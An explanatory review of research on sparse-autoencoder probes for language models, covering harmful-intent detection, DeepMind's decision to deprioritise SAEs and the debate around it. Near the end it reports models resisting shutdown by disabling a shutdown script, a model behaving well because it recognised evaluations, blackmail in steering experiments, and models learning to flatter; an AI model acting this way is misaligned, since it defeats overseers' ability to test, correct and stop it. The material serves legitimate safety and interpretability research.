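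The baselines were logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on compressed activations, a nearest-neighbour method, a method that combines many decision trees, and a small neural network. The SAE probes used only logistic regression, but on latents from several SAEs. A first trial with every available SAE showed that the number of latents in the dictionary hardly mattered. Probes did better when more latents fired on each token and when the probes could use more latents. The team therefore used the least sparse SAEs at three dictionary sizes. This went against the original idea that fewer and cleaner concepts would help.

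The team used its "quiver of arrows" procedure for three of the five conditions. The procedure works only if the validation data resemble the test data, which they don't when some labels are wrong or the test data are of a different kind. For those two conditions, the team instead compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe.

| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Effect of SAE probes |
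|---|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | up to 1,024 training examples | pool with and without SAE probes | slight decrease |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | pool with and without SAE probes | no average gain |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | pool with and without SAE probes | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | logistic regression against one SAE probe | no average gain |
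| Shifted data | 8 datasets with altered test sets | logistic regression against one SAE probe | often worse |

With ample data, the selection procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. In the harder conditions, it picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets. So SAE probes often scored best on validation data, but choosing them didn't raise the average test score.

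The shifted data are the most direct test of the hypothesis that sparse probes generalise better. For three of the eight datasets, the team translated the test prompts into another language. For three others, they altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The other two were existing, harder versions of grammar and logical entailment tests. SAE probes often lost more accuracy under these shifts than logistic regression did.

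Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why SAE probes had done badly on three datasets. They first suspected that the probes relied on latents unrelated to the task. To test this, they had a language model describe the eight latents each probe used and a second model rank the descriptions by relevance. Dropping the less relevant latents raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another. For the third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. These gains were much smaller than the total drop between ordinary and shifted data, so irrelevant latents could not be the main cause.

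The other possibility was that the relevant latents did not generalise. One dataset tests whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", and the SAE has a latent with exactly that description. This latent alone reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English test sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. The team then translated the phrase into 15 languages, and the latent fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French. Its description was accurate for the English passages it was based on, but the latent detects an English phrase rather than the broader concept of a living room.

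That seems to contradict Anthropic's result, where the SAE classifier handled translated prompts better than the dense probe. Differences in setup could explain this. Anthropic's classifier used many latents from an SAE trained on text that was 90% about biology, while the "living room" latent came from a general-purpose SAE. Neither team tested whether specialised training explains the difference.

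Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to reproduce Anthropic's advantage from max-pooling. With the last-token probes they used in most of their work, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooled latents, the figure rose to 19.6%, but the comparison was unequal because the SAE probe used every token and the baseline used only one. Max-pooling the raw activations doesn't fix this well. A latent's highest value measures how strongly the concept appeared anywhere in the prompt, but a single entry of an activation usually means nothing by itself. For example, if two tokens have toy activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3), a probe with weights (1, 1) scores each token 0. Taking the highest value of each entry gives (3, 3), which scores 6, although neither token had that activation.

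So the team built a stronger baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which learns which tokens to read:

score = Σ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector q sets each token's weight, and the learned vector v is used to classify. Both sums run over all tokens. If three tokens have xₜ · q equal to 0, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the third token nearly determines the score. When this probe was added to the baselines, and both the SAE probes and the baselines could use either pooled or last-token versions, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The pooling experiment used a random sample of 60 datasets, and the three percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Whatever the exact counts, the apparent SAE advantage and its disappearance depend on a few datasets.

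In a post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels describe this as a recurring pattern. Early on, SAE probes seemed to win on very noisy datasets, but only because the researchers were reporting whichever method scored best on the test set. When they chose by validation score instead, they could no longer tell in advance which method would win. They write that they "really wanted SAEs to win". The paper, which Kantamneni and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, treats the result as one piece of evidence about how useful SAEs are, and grants that even a perfect dictionary of the model's own concepts might help a probe only a little.

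The SAE probes might have done better with more tuning. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE probes beat baselines on safety-relevant datasets. Those probes pooled latents over tokens, reduced each latent to on or off, and used the whole dictionary. But the baselines used a single token, the same imbalance that had produced the 19.6%. Reducing latents to on or off didn't help significantly when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

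### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test

Few of the 113 datasets concern safety. Smith and colleagues tested probes on a task closer to what a developer would deploy, detecting whether a user's prompt to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had harmful intent. The label depended on the request and not on the model's response, so a prompt with a successful jailbreak still counted as harmful.

They built the training data from a public set of harmful requests and a public set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and added harmless look-alikes, which contain alarming text but ask for something innocent, such as counting the words in it. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other sources, including a set of prompts that sound toxic but aren't, and included two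 jailbreaks and two kinds of look-alike that did not appear in training. Where jailbreaks varied in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training set.

Dense linear probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. The team was surprised that a linear classifier did so well on a concept that seems complicated.

Probes using one SAE latent fell clearly short even on the training data, but those using several fitted it and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The summary of the work puts the number needed at about 20, but in the detailed results 5 or more largely closed the gap. Out of distribution, the sparse probes lost more performance than the dense ones, contrary to the prediction. Choosing latents by the difference in average strength between the classes gave similar results to choosing them with a penalised regression.

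Smith and colleagues worried that their comparison had been unfair to the SAEs. The public SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary web-style text laid out as user messages, without any conversations written by the model, so they might lack latents for things that come up mainly in chat. The team trained new SAEs on chat data from scratch and, separately, continued training the existing ones on chat data. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, and the team used continued training from then on because it took less compute. The best single-latent probes from these SAEs sometimes came close to the dense probe, but overall chat training closed only about half the gap. Replacing some latents with fresh random ones before the extra training made no significant difference to probing. Adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training mixture also made no significant difference,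 which counts somewhat against the idea that specialised training explains Anthropic's better result on translated prompts.

They also measured how much the SAE loses before any choice of latents. They passed each activation through the SAE, took the reconstruction x̂, and trained a dense probe on it. This probe had all 3,584 entries to work with, so a limit on the number of latents could not explain any shortfall. Compared with the probe on the original activations, its AUROC dropped as follows:

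| SAE | Training data | New data of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original public SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE with extra training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With a drop of 0.048 from 0.999, the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in twenty, compared with about one in a thousand for the dense probe. In distribution, the loss is too small to notice, probably because many directions in the activations separate the training classes. Losing some of them does little harm until the data change and only a few still work. An SAE developer who checked only in-distribution accuracy would wrongly conclude that the reconstruction kept all the relevant information.

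Two features of the test limit what one can infer from it. The dense probe scored 0.999, so the experiment could not have shown a large SAE advantage. The team had also used the SAE to clean the data. Early on, they noticed that a latent for question marks was among the best at separating the classes, because only the harmless set contained questions, and they then removed formatting differences of this sort. The dense probe benefited from that cleaning and might have generalised worse without it. The team thought they could probably have found the flaws in other ways, given more time.

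Max-pooling helped only a little here. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma gathers its information about the prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn, so reading that position alone is nearly enough. In Anthropic's biology data, the evidence may have been spread across more positions. Around the same time, Apollo Research also found that dense probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

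### Four possible explanations

Smith and colleagues list four things that could have gone wrong, each with different consequences for SAE research. The first is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not give a good sparse probe. This could mean that SAEs are the wrong tool for the concepts people care about, or only that harm is a vague category that depends on the values of the people labelling the data. The team notes that the linear probe generalised well, which is hard to explain if the labels are vague.

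The second explanation is that the concept is simple but the SAE learned its parts badly. The "living room" latent, for example, looks right but covers only part of the concept. The third is that the dictionary lacks some of the needed directions, so the probe has to approximate them with others. The loss in the reconstructions supports this, though it can't show which directions are missing. If either explanation is right, better SAE training could help.

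The fourth is the gap in the original argument, which is that the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, giving a sparse probe no reason to prefer the real ones. In that case, a person could read the descriptions and remove the suspicious latents. Smith and colleagues had in effect already done this when they cleaned the data, and the sparse probes still lost. Similarly, Kantamneni and colleagues recovered only a small part of the loss by removing the less relevant latents.

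Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of the four, and they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution. The experiment and similar results from other groups led them to give SAE research a lower priority.

A reader of their post objected that SAEs might be finding the concepts the model uses, and that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who built the datasets. A probe trained on human labels would then be bound to do well at predicting human labels. The reader proposed testing instead whether the SAE can predict something about the model, such as whether it will refuse a request. This is a fair objection to treating the result as evidence about whether SAEs find the model's real concepts. But for a developer who needs to flag requests that people consider harmful, the human labels are the right target, and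 the dense probe worked better.

### Whether later SAEs narrow the gap

If the second or third explanation is right, better SAEs should give better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probes on the newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant, even though the newer designs reconstruct activations more accurately at a given sparsity. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness, and suggested training SAEs directly for their intended tasks.

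The most favourable later result came from OpenAI's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), which used an SAE with 512,000 latents on GPT-4o activations. Tillman and Mossing tested it on 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for restricted content such as harassment and violence, on the model's own factual errors, and on film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on most of these tasks. With plenty of training data, 10 latents were enough for a competitive harassment probe. Film reviews were the exception, probably because the last token already carries most of the sentiment information.

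The advantage did not hold out of distribution. In two of their four tests, SAE probes generalised worse than ordinary probes with the same in-distribution score, and they did especially poorly when trained on English passages and tested on other languages. This agrees more with the "living room" result than with Anthropic's. Tillman and Mossing had given their SAE extra training on conversations but none on the tasks. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they found that max-pooling raw activations made dense probes worse, although Anthropic had seen it help on synthetic data. They did not compare against an attention-pooled probe, the baseline that had removed more than half of the SAE wins in the earlier study. They report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset matched or slightly beat all of their methods.

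Results from image models give some support to the original hypothesis. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers on SAE latents generalised to shifted images better than classifiers on the original activations, except for ResNet, an older type of image network, where the SAE classifiers did worse.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hypothesis was right but that SAEs are a bad way to carry it out. A model may store far more concepts than an activation has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. A linear probe may then be unable to read off a concept that adds linearly to the activation, because other active concepts interfere. In the paper's example, a model has a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. A suitable nonlinear method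 could recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear one would need about 20,000. A typical large model has around 4,000.

They tested this on artificial data whose true concepts they knew. They held certain combinations of concepts out of the training set, so the test contained familiar concepts in unfamiliar pairings. This is roughly like training on prompts that mention poison in chemistry questions and testing on prompts that mention poison in fiction. They then compared SAEs with sparse coding, an older technique that has no encoder. Instead, it searches from scratch for the few dictionary directions that best add up to each new activation.

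With the true dictionary, sparse coding predicted the label with about 97% accuracy on the unfamiliar pairings, at every size tested. When it learned its own dictionary, it beat the linear probe (92% against 83%) with up to about 500 concepts, but with thousands of concepts it learned bad directions and did worse than the probe. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the linear probe. Replacing the SAE's encoder with sparse coding while keeping the SAE's dictionary did not help, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure to the dictionary.

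On artificial data, this is good evidence for the second and third explanations. It can't test the first, because the experimenters defined the label as a simple function of one concept. The results were also much closer on real language models. Across eight text-classification datasets on Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for the linear probe and 94.6% for an SAE. Those tests were all in distribution, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public dataset that holds out combinations of concepts in ordinary text. Google DeepMind's dense probe lost almost no performance on new jailbreaks, so a linear direction was enough for harmful intent, at least. That is evidence against the argument that linear probes must fail under interference.

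Another possible cause is the way developers measure SAE quality. In many models, a few entries of the activation, called massive activations, take enormous values on certain tokens, mostly regardless of the text's meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that one direction can then account for up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. An SAE that reproduces this direction gets an excellent reconstruction score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside that direction.

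To fix this, they remove the dominant direction from the activation before passing it to the SAE and add it back afterwards. At the same sparsity, this reduced the error on the remaining content by between 0.8% and 33.9%, depending on the model. It also made the most important latents much more consistent between training runs in the affected models. But it hardly changed sparse probing accuracy with 20 latents on four standard tasks, which included film-review sentiment and news topics. The average difference between repaired and ordinary SAEs was less than one percentage point for every model, and individual results ranged from 2.4 points worse to 3.1 points better.

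Massive activations also cannot account for much of the earlier results, because the Gemma 2 models were the least affected of the ten that Delisle and Tan studied. For the public SAEs used with those models, the error outside the dominant direction was only 2% to 5% higher than the reported error. Sparse probing can also improve while reconstruction gets worse. Saraswatula and Klindt, whom Delisle and Tan cite, found this when they trained SAEs on activations rescaled so that no direction dominated.

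## Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritise sparse autoencoders, and the dispute over it

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had trained Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs used in AxBench and in the main probing tests on Gemma, and had spent much of 2024 trying to improve the method. When Smith and colleagues published the harmful-intent experiment in March 2025, they also announced that the team was deprioritising SAE research.

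### What the team announced

The team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on SAEs themselves, such as new designs and training methods. It would still use SAEs where they helped. Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not consider SAEs useless and did not want everyone to stop working on them. They might return to the subject if they found an especially promising direction or if someone made real progress on the known defects. In the meantime, they planned to compare models before and after further training, study model organisms of deception, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

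They also speculated that the field had put too much effort into SAEs, and predicted that SAEs and related methods were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so. The related methods included transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of one of the model's components from its input. SAEs could still be useful even if both claims are true.

Smith and colleagues advised people who kept working on SAEs to spend less time lowering reconstruction error and more time on specific defects, such as feature absorption. Suppose one latent stands for words beginning with S and another for snakes. Both should fire on the word "snake", but training penalises each active latent, so the SAE may learn to fire only the snake latent. The first latent then has an exception that its description doesn't mention. Matryoshka SAEs reduce this problem by requiring a small part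 of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, which pushes that part to learn general concepts without such exceptions. The team cited them as a hopeful sign.

### Why the team changed course

Smith and colleagues called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also gave weight to three other negative results from the period: the 113-dataset probing study, the unlearning experiment and AxBench's steering comparison. Two of these three involved members of the team. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the harmful-intent test, co-wrote the unlearning paper, and Neel Nanda supervised the 113-dataset study. The results were therefore less independent than they appear, although any bias among these researchers would more likely have favoured SAEs.

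The positive results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't reassure the DeepMind team. SAEs tended to clearly beat baselines only in narrow settings, such as controlling whether a model writes regular expressions (patterns for searching text), a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily. The team did see some promise in using SAEs to remove concepts from image generators, audit models and suggest hypotheses about labelled text.

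The team's other concern was defects in the SAEs themselves. Besides absorption, latents often failed to fire on text that matched their descriptions, as the "living room" latent did with French text, and weak activations often seemed to have no clear meaning. The team also doubted that a model has a single true list of concepts for an SAE to find.

These reasons support Smith and colleagues' argument that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat baselines. The strength of this argument depends on where people had looked for such tasks, and critics of the decision focused on this.

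### Why better SAE scores did not settle the matter

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary against, so in 2024 Google DeepMind's team measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. Google DeepMind later called this a significant tactical error in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The scores improved, but the team could not say what a smaller, still non-zero error would let anyone do. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, and that he learned more once the team asked which tasks SAEs could help with.

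Readability scores can also mislead, because researchers usually average them over many latents. In his part of the March post, Callum McDougall described an extreme hypothetical case, an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents. About 3,600 of them, roughly one for each entry of the activation, are unreadable and do all the reconstruction, while the other 127,000 each detect one particular pair of words. About 97% of the latents have a perfect description, so the average is excellent even though the reconstruction remains unexplained. McDougall recommended weighting each latent by how often it fires, which would reveal the problem.

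*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scoring to SAEs trained on Pythia models, a family of open research models in many sizes, and to SAEs trained on versions of those models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings the two sets of SAEs received similar scores for readability and reconstruction. One likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about which word it has just received, so a latent can fire on a single word and be easy to describe.

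A high readability score alone can't show that an SAE has recovered anything the model learned. The latents of a trained model may still be meaningful, since two dictionaries can get the same average score while one contains more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues propose measuring abstractness directly and including random networks as a routine baseline.

### The argument from probing

A sceptic could turn the harmful-intent experiment into a short argument:

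1. If latents were the concepts a model really uses, a probe restricted to a few of them should generalise better than a dense probe.
2. It generalises worse.
3. So the latents are not the concepts the model uses.

Smith and colleagues expected something like the first premise when they designed the test. Their published conclusion is more cautious, and they listed several possible causes. They argued that, whatever the cause, a linear probe found a usable direction for an important concept and the SAE did not, and that this is evidence against SAEs as a practical tool.

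The argument is valid, and other probing studies broadly support the second premise, so the dispute concerns the first. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, rejected the first premise in an exchange with Nanda on X. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts, with nothing missing, might not give sparse probes that generalise much better. In his view, the experiment tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false however good the SAE is.

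A reader of the March post reached a similar conclusion by a simpler route. An SAE computes its latents from the activation and loses some information on the way, so a probe on latents sees no more than a probe on the activation itself. The reader added that latents are "basically linear", so that an SAE probe can learn only some of the rules open to a linear probe. For a probe that uses one latent at one token this is nearly exact. The latent's strength is

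z = ReLU(e · x + c)

where e is that latent's row of encoder weights. The strength rises whenever e · x rises, until it reaches the floor at zero. The probe therefore ranks prompts as a linear probe with weights e would, except that it can't tell apart the prompts for which the latent is silent.

With several latents the claim is only approximate, because each latent is separately set to zero when its input is negative. Suppose a prompt is about violence and unrelated to fraud, so the violence latent's input is 3 and the fraud latent's is −5. A linear probe that adds the two inputs gets −2, while a probe that adds the latents gets 3 + 0 = 3. The sparse probe can therefore express "violence or fraud" more cleanly than a linear probe can. But it has no additional information, so any advantage must come from the restriction, which may keep it from learning bad rules.

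Evidence on the first premise is mixed. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data, a method given the true dictionary generalised well, but the labels were simple by design. Smith and colleagues came to doubt the premise themselves. Marks seems to be right that the failure of sparse probes doesn't by itself show that SAEs miss the model's concepts.

Another result from the same experiment is stronger evidence against the SAEs. Dense probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also lost accuracy on new kinds of data, and this result doesn't depend on any assumption about sparse classifiers. Unlike Marks's hypothetical SAE, which has nothing missing, this one had lost information relevant to harmful intent.

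In his replies, Nanda wrote that the original hopes for SAEs were that they would find things nobody expected, represent them crisply, and ideally break an activation down completely. The probing test was relevant to the second and third. He argued that if SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The size of the gap suggested to him that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. He also said that his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved, and that it was awkward to announce the decision alongside this research, which was only one of many reasons for it.

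### Does the result count against SAEs or against interpretability?

Marks also thought the team had drawn too narrow a lesson. He considers a linear probe used only as a classifier to be a non-interpretability baseline. On that view, if SAEs lose to such a probe, that shows the task didn't need interpretability, which is evidence against interpretability research as a whole more than against SAEs in particular.

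He separated the kinds of evidence the team had cited. In his view, defects such as poor reconstruction should lower one's opinion of SAEs. When someone finds a good simple method for a task on which SAEs had seemed the best, it shows both that the SAE's success was less impressive than it looked and that tasks where interpretability has an edge are rarer. His examples included plain search through training data, which was a good baseline in an auditing game. When an obvious baseline wins outright, he thought people should almost always conclude that the field needs interpretability less than they had supposed.

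Conmy agreed with most of this. He had become less optimistic about interpretability in general since the first experiments, and had moved to evaluations and to uses of model internals that don't aim at understanding. Google DeepMind later drew the same line in its own definitions, which sort research by what it uses and what it is for:

| | To understand or explain a model | For other purposes |
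|---|---|---|
| White-box methods | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals", such as probes that monitor for misuse |
| Black-box methods | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a model's written reasoning or prefilling | Standard machine learning |

The dense probe for harmful intent belongs in the top right of this table. Its success is encouraging for people who work with activations, but it doesn't support the idea that understanding a model helps to monitor it.

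Marks's third complaint was about the choice of tasks. He was pleased that researchers had begun to test interpretability on practical problems, but he thought they had been bad at picking problems where it had a realistic chance of success. Nanda conceded that the choice could be much better and asked for suggestions. He was keen on tasks that involve debugging a model, partly because of an auditing game Marks had worked on.

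Marks objected to probes that choose a few latents by statistics alone. He would accept as fairer a test in which a person reads the latents' descriptions and then allows or forbids particular ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something close to this when they dropped the latents that a language model ranked as least relevant, which recovered only a small part of the loss. A careful person might do better than their automatic ranking, so this is only weak evidence that human selection would not help much.

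One of the post's authors, apparently Senthooran Rajamanoharan, replied at greater length. He compared SAEs with clustering methods, which sort data into groups without labels. Clustering gives a quick first look at unfamiliar data but often draws boundaries in odd places, and once a researcher has a definite hypothesis, a method trained with labels will probably test it better. He was not sure that SAEs beat black-box methods even at suggesting hypotheses, since black-box methods need no access to the model's internals and no compute-intensive training in advance. He still thought interpretability worth pursuing, because black-box methods may stop being good enough as models change.

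Marks accepted the comparison with clustering and said he had always treated SAEs that way. He had not realised how many people hoped for "enumerative safety", a plan to list everything a model represents, accurately enough to confirm that none of it is dangerous. He agreed that anyone who had counted on that should now be much less hopeful. He expected that if interpretability will ever be useful, "vague interpretability should already be useful".

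### Oversight without the right data

If SAEs are mainly useful for a first look, their value lies in finding problems nobody anticipated. Marks put only about 35% of interpretability's expected value there. He thought most of the value comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data separate good reasoning from bad.

His central example is a model trained on answers that people have approved. It could learn to give the answer it believes or the answer the person believes. The two rules produce the same output except where people are wrong, and there the labels are wrong too, so neither a probe nor fine-tuning can use this data to distinguish them. A researcher who could see which concepts the model uses, however, could switch off the ones about what the person wants to hear.

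Marks, Rager and colleagues had built a small version of this problem in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which introduced SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on profession, gender or both, and nothing in the training data would correct it. They tested it on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated.

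In SHIFT, the researcher first estimates how much the classifier's output depends on each SAE latent. A person then reads about the most influential latents and decides which are irrelevant to the task, and the researcher sets those to zero inside the model. The researcher may then retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies, which is less risky now that most of the gender information is gone. None of these steps requires biographies of female professors or male nurses.

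On a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the classifier trained on biased data was 63% accurate on the balanced test, compared with 93% for one trained on balanced data. SHIFT with retraining also reached 93%.

Tim Hua showed that the task was easier than it looked. In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, he repeated the ablation but switched off only some of the 55 latents. Ten of them came from an SAE placed just after the model's embedding, where each token's vector depends on that token alone, so a latent can respond to "she" or "Mr" but can't represent an idea that depends on context. He also tried the word-deletion baseline, removing pronouns and gendered titles before training a probe. "Worst group" in the table means accuracy on the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handled worst.

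| Method | Accuracy on balanced test | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, all 55 latents off | 88.5% | 76% |
| Only the 10 embedding latents off | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 latents off | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Ten word-level latents accounted for most of SHIFT's effect, and deleting the words worked as well as the full method. On another model, Hua reached 92.7% by training on the embeddings alone after removing the gendered words.

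The baseline's win depends on the choice of layer. At layer 4, which SHIFT's classifier used, deletion scored 86.5%, below SHIFT. It matched the retrained SHIFT classifier only at layer 1, and a researcher with only the biased biographies would have had no balanced data to show that layer 1 was better. This is a small point in SHIFT's favour, but it doesn't undermine Hua's main criticism. He concluded that the dataset is a poor test of SHIFT and didn't claim that SHIFT is a bad method.

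Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, and said this made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. A commenter on Hua's post worried that SHIFT may have succeeded here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. If so, it would fail wherever word deletion fails. The commenter saw only very weak evidence that SHIFT works more generally, and suggested comparing the two methods on other tasks.

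Marks maintained that the conceptual argument still held. He had said he knew of only one other kind of method that could remove a known bias without labelled examples of it, which was to use networks designed to pass their reasoning through a layer of named concepts. Word deletion is another, but it works only when a short list of words identifies the unwanted concept, and nobody can write such a list for "tells people what they want to hear". Hua suggested testing SHIFT on concepts like this, for example by using it to make a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) give flattery lower scores.

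In a discussion titled *Hard DBIC*, about telling apart classifiers that behave identically on all the available data, a participant objected that researchers interpret latents by looking at general text, which does contain female professors and male nurses, so SHIFT might indirectly use the data it claims to do without. The reply was that the latents would be about as easy to interpret from the biased biographies alone. That seems plausible for gender, since a latent that fires on "she" is easy to recognise in any text, but it is less clear for flattery, where all the available text might fit two different interpretations of a latent.

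Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice, since a team could put the effort it would have spent on interpretability into collecting better data. A few months later, Google DeepMind's own researchers described a case where that may not work. A capable model may notice hints that it is in training, and developers can't realistically remove them all. Google DeepMind describes a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang motivated by this concern. Every training example contained a misleading cue, and they stopped the model from learning it without changing the data, by removing the parts of the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept during fine-tuning. This is the kind of problem Marks described, and the solution resembles SHIFT applied during training.

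### What the laboratories did next

In December 2025 the team, which had already changed course on SAEs, did the same for interpretability as a whole. It had once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. Under the new programme, which Google DeepMind calls pragmatic interpretability, each project starts from a long-term safety goal and a measurable proxy task on today's models. Researchers first try prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's reasoning, and build something more complicated only if these fail.

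The main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. SAEs did no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts. Google DeepMind admits that in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. It also notes that the vector might itself contain some misalignment and so cause the behaviour it seems to reveal, though the team doubts this. Jack Lindsey, who led the Anthropic work, reported that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it resort to blackmail, so it took more work to understand what was going on.

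The team's other example used only black-box methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

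SAEs have a smaller role in this programme. Google DeepMind considers them good at finding unexpected things in a model, but advises researchers who already know what to look for to build a dataset instead. Nanda told an audience that on known concepts SAEs "lost to dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes". The team mentions a counterexample, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAE classifiers were better at spotting personal information, although they did worse when all the text was in English.

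The team nevertheless released more SAEs than before. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) came out later that month and covers every size of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The company believes it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they released it in response to a surge of work using SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour. Google DeepMind repeated in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that fundamental SAE research remains a low priority. Both statements are consistent with the March decision, which had kept SAEs as a tool.

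The release also includes repairs for defects that the March post had described. It uses a version of Matryoshka training against absorption, and each SAE trained on a base model has a counterpart with extra training for the chat version. It also discourages latents that fire on a large share of all tokens, which tend to be hard to interpret. The older penalty depended only on the average firing rate, so two latents firing on 1% and 19% of tokens cost the same as two firing on 10% each. In March the team had tried adding a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate f. In simplified form:

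penalty = Σ f (1 + f / f₀)

With f₀ set at 10%, the penalty is about 0.56 for the uneven pair and 0.40 for the even pair, so training now avoids the very frequent latent. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was an improvement, because some frequent latents might represent something real, and the penalty might only split an unreadable latent into several rarer, equally unreadable ones.

OpenAI took a more ambitious route in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (November 2025), which describes training new models to work in simpler steps that researchers can trace. An SAE tries to untangle an ordinary model after training, whereas this method changes the training so that there is less to untangle. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls the approach "a very ambitious bet" and presents it as a complement to analysing ordinary models. OpenAI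 had not dropped SAEs, since Tillman and Mossing tested them on GPT-4o that year. Google DeepMind acknowledges progress on models built to be interpretable, but sees no sign that they will become cheap enough for frontier use.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the work on scaling SAEs to GPT-4, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published a few days after the pragmatic programme. He argued that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful explanations of how networks compute, and that a mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to tell what is really going on. He later said this was his own opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. A commenter on the pragmatic programme objected that researchers can almost never predict the use of the most important discoveries, and that Newton could not have justified his work by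 its payoff within ten years. The Google DeepMind team had anticipated this objection and conceded that it might be right. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do, but the team's answer is that most researchers already prefer such work, so the next person to join the field will probably add more by being practical.

Anthropic continued to develop related methods. Around the time of the March announcement, it published work on cross-layer transcoders, which trace how latents in one layer influence those in later layers. Conmy called this work exciting but still thought SAEs had produced too little for the effort the field had put into them. Lindsey's team later used SAE latents, along with probes, steering and prefilling, to audit new Claude models. In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced natural-language autoencoders, which don't need a dictionary of latents. Published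 work can't settle whether Anthropic or OpenAI also cut back on SAEs without announcing it, because it shows which methods a company still uses but not how many people work on them.

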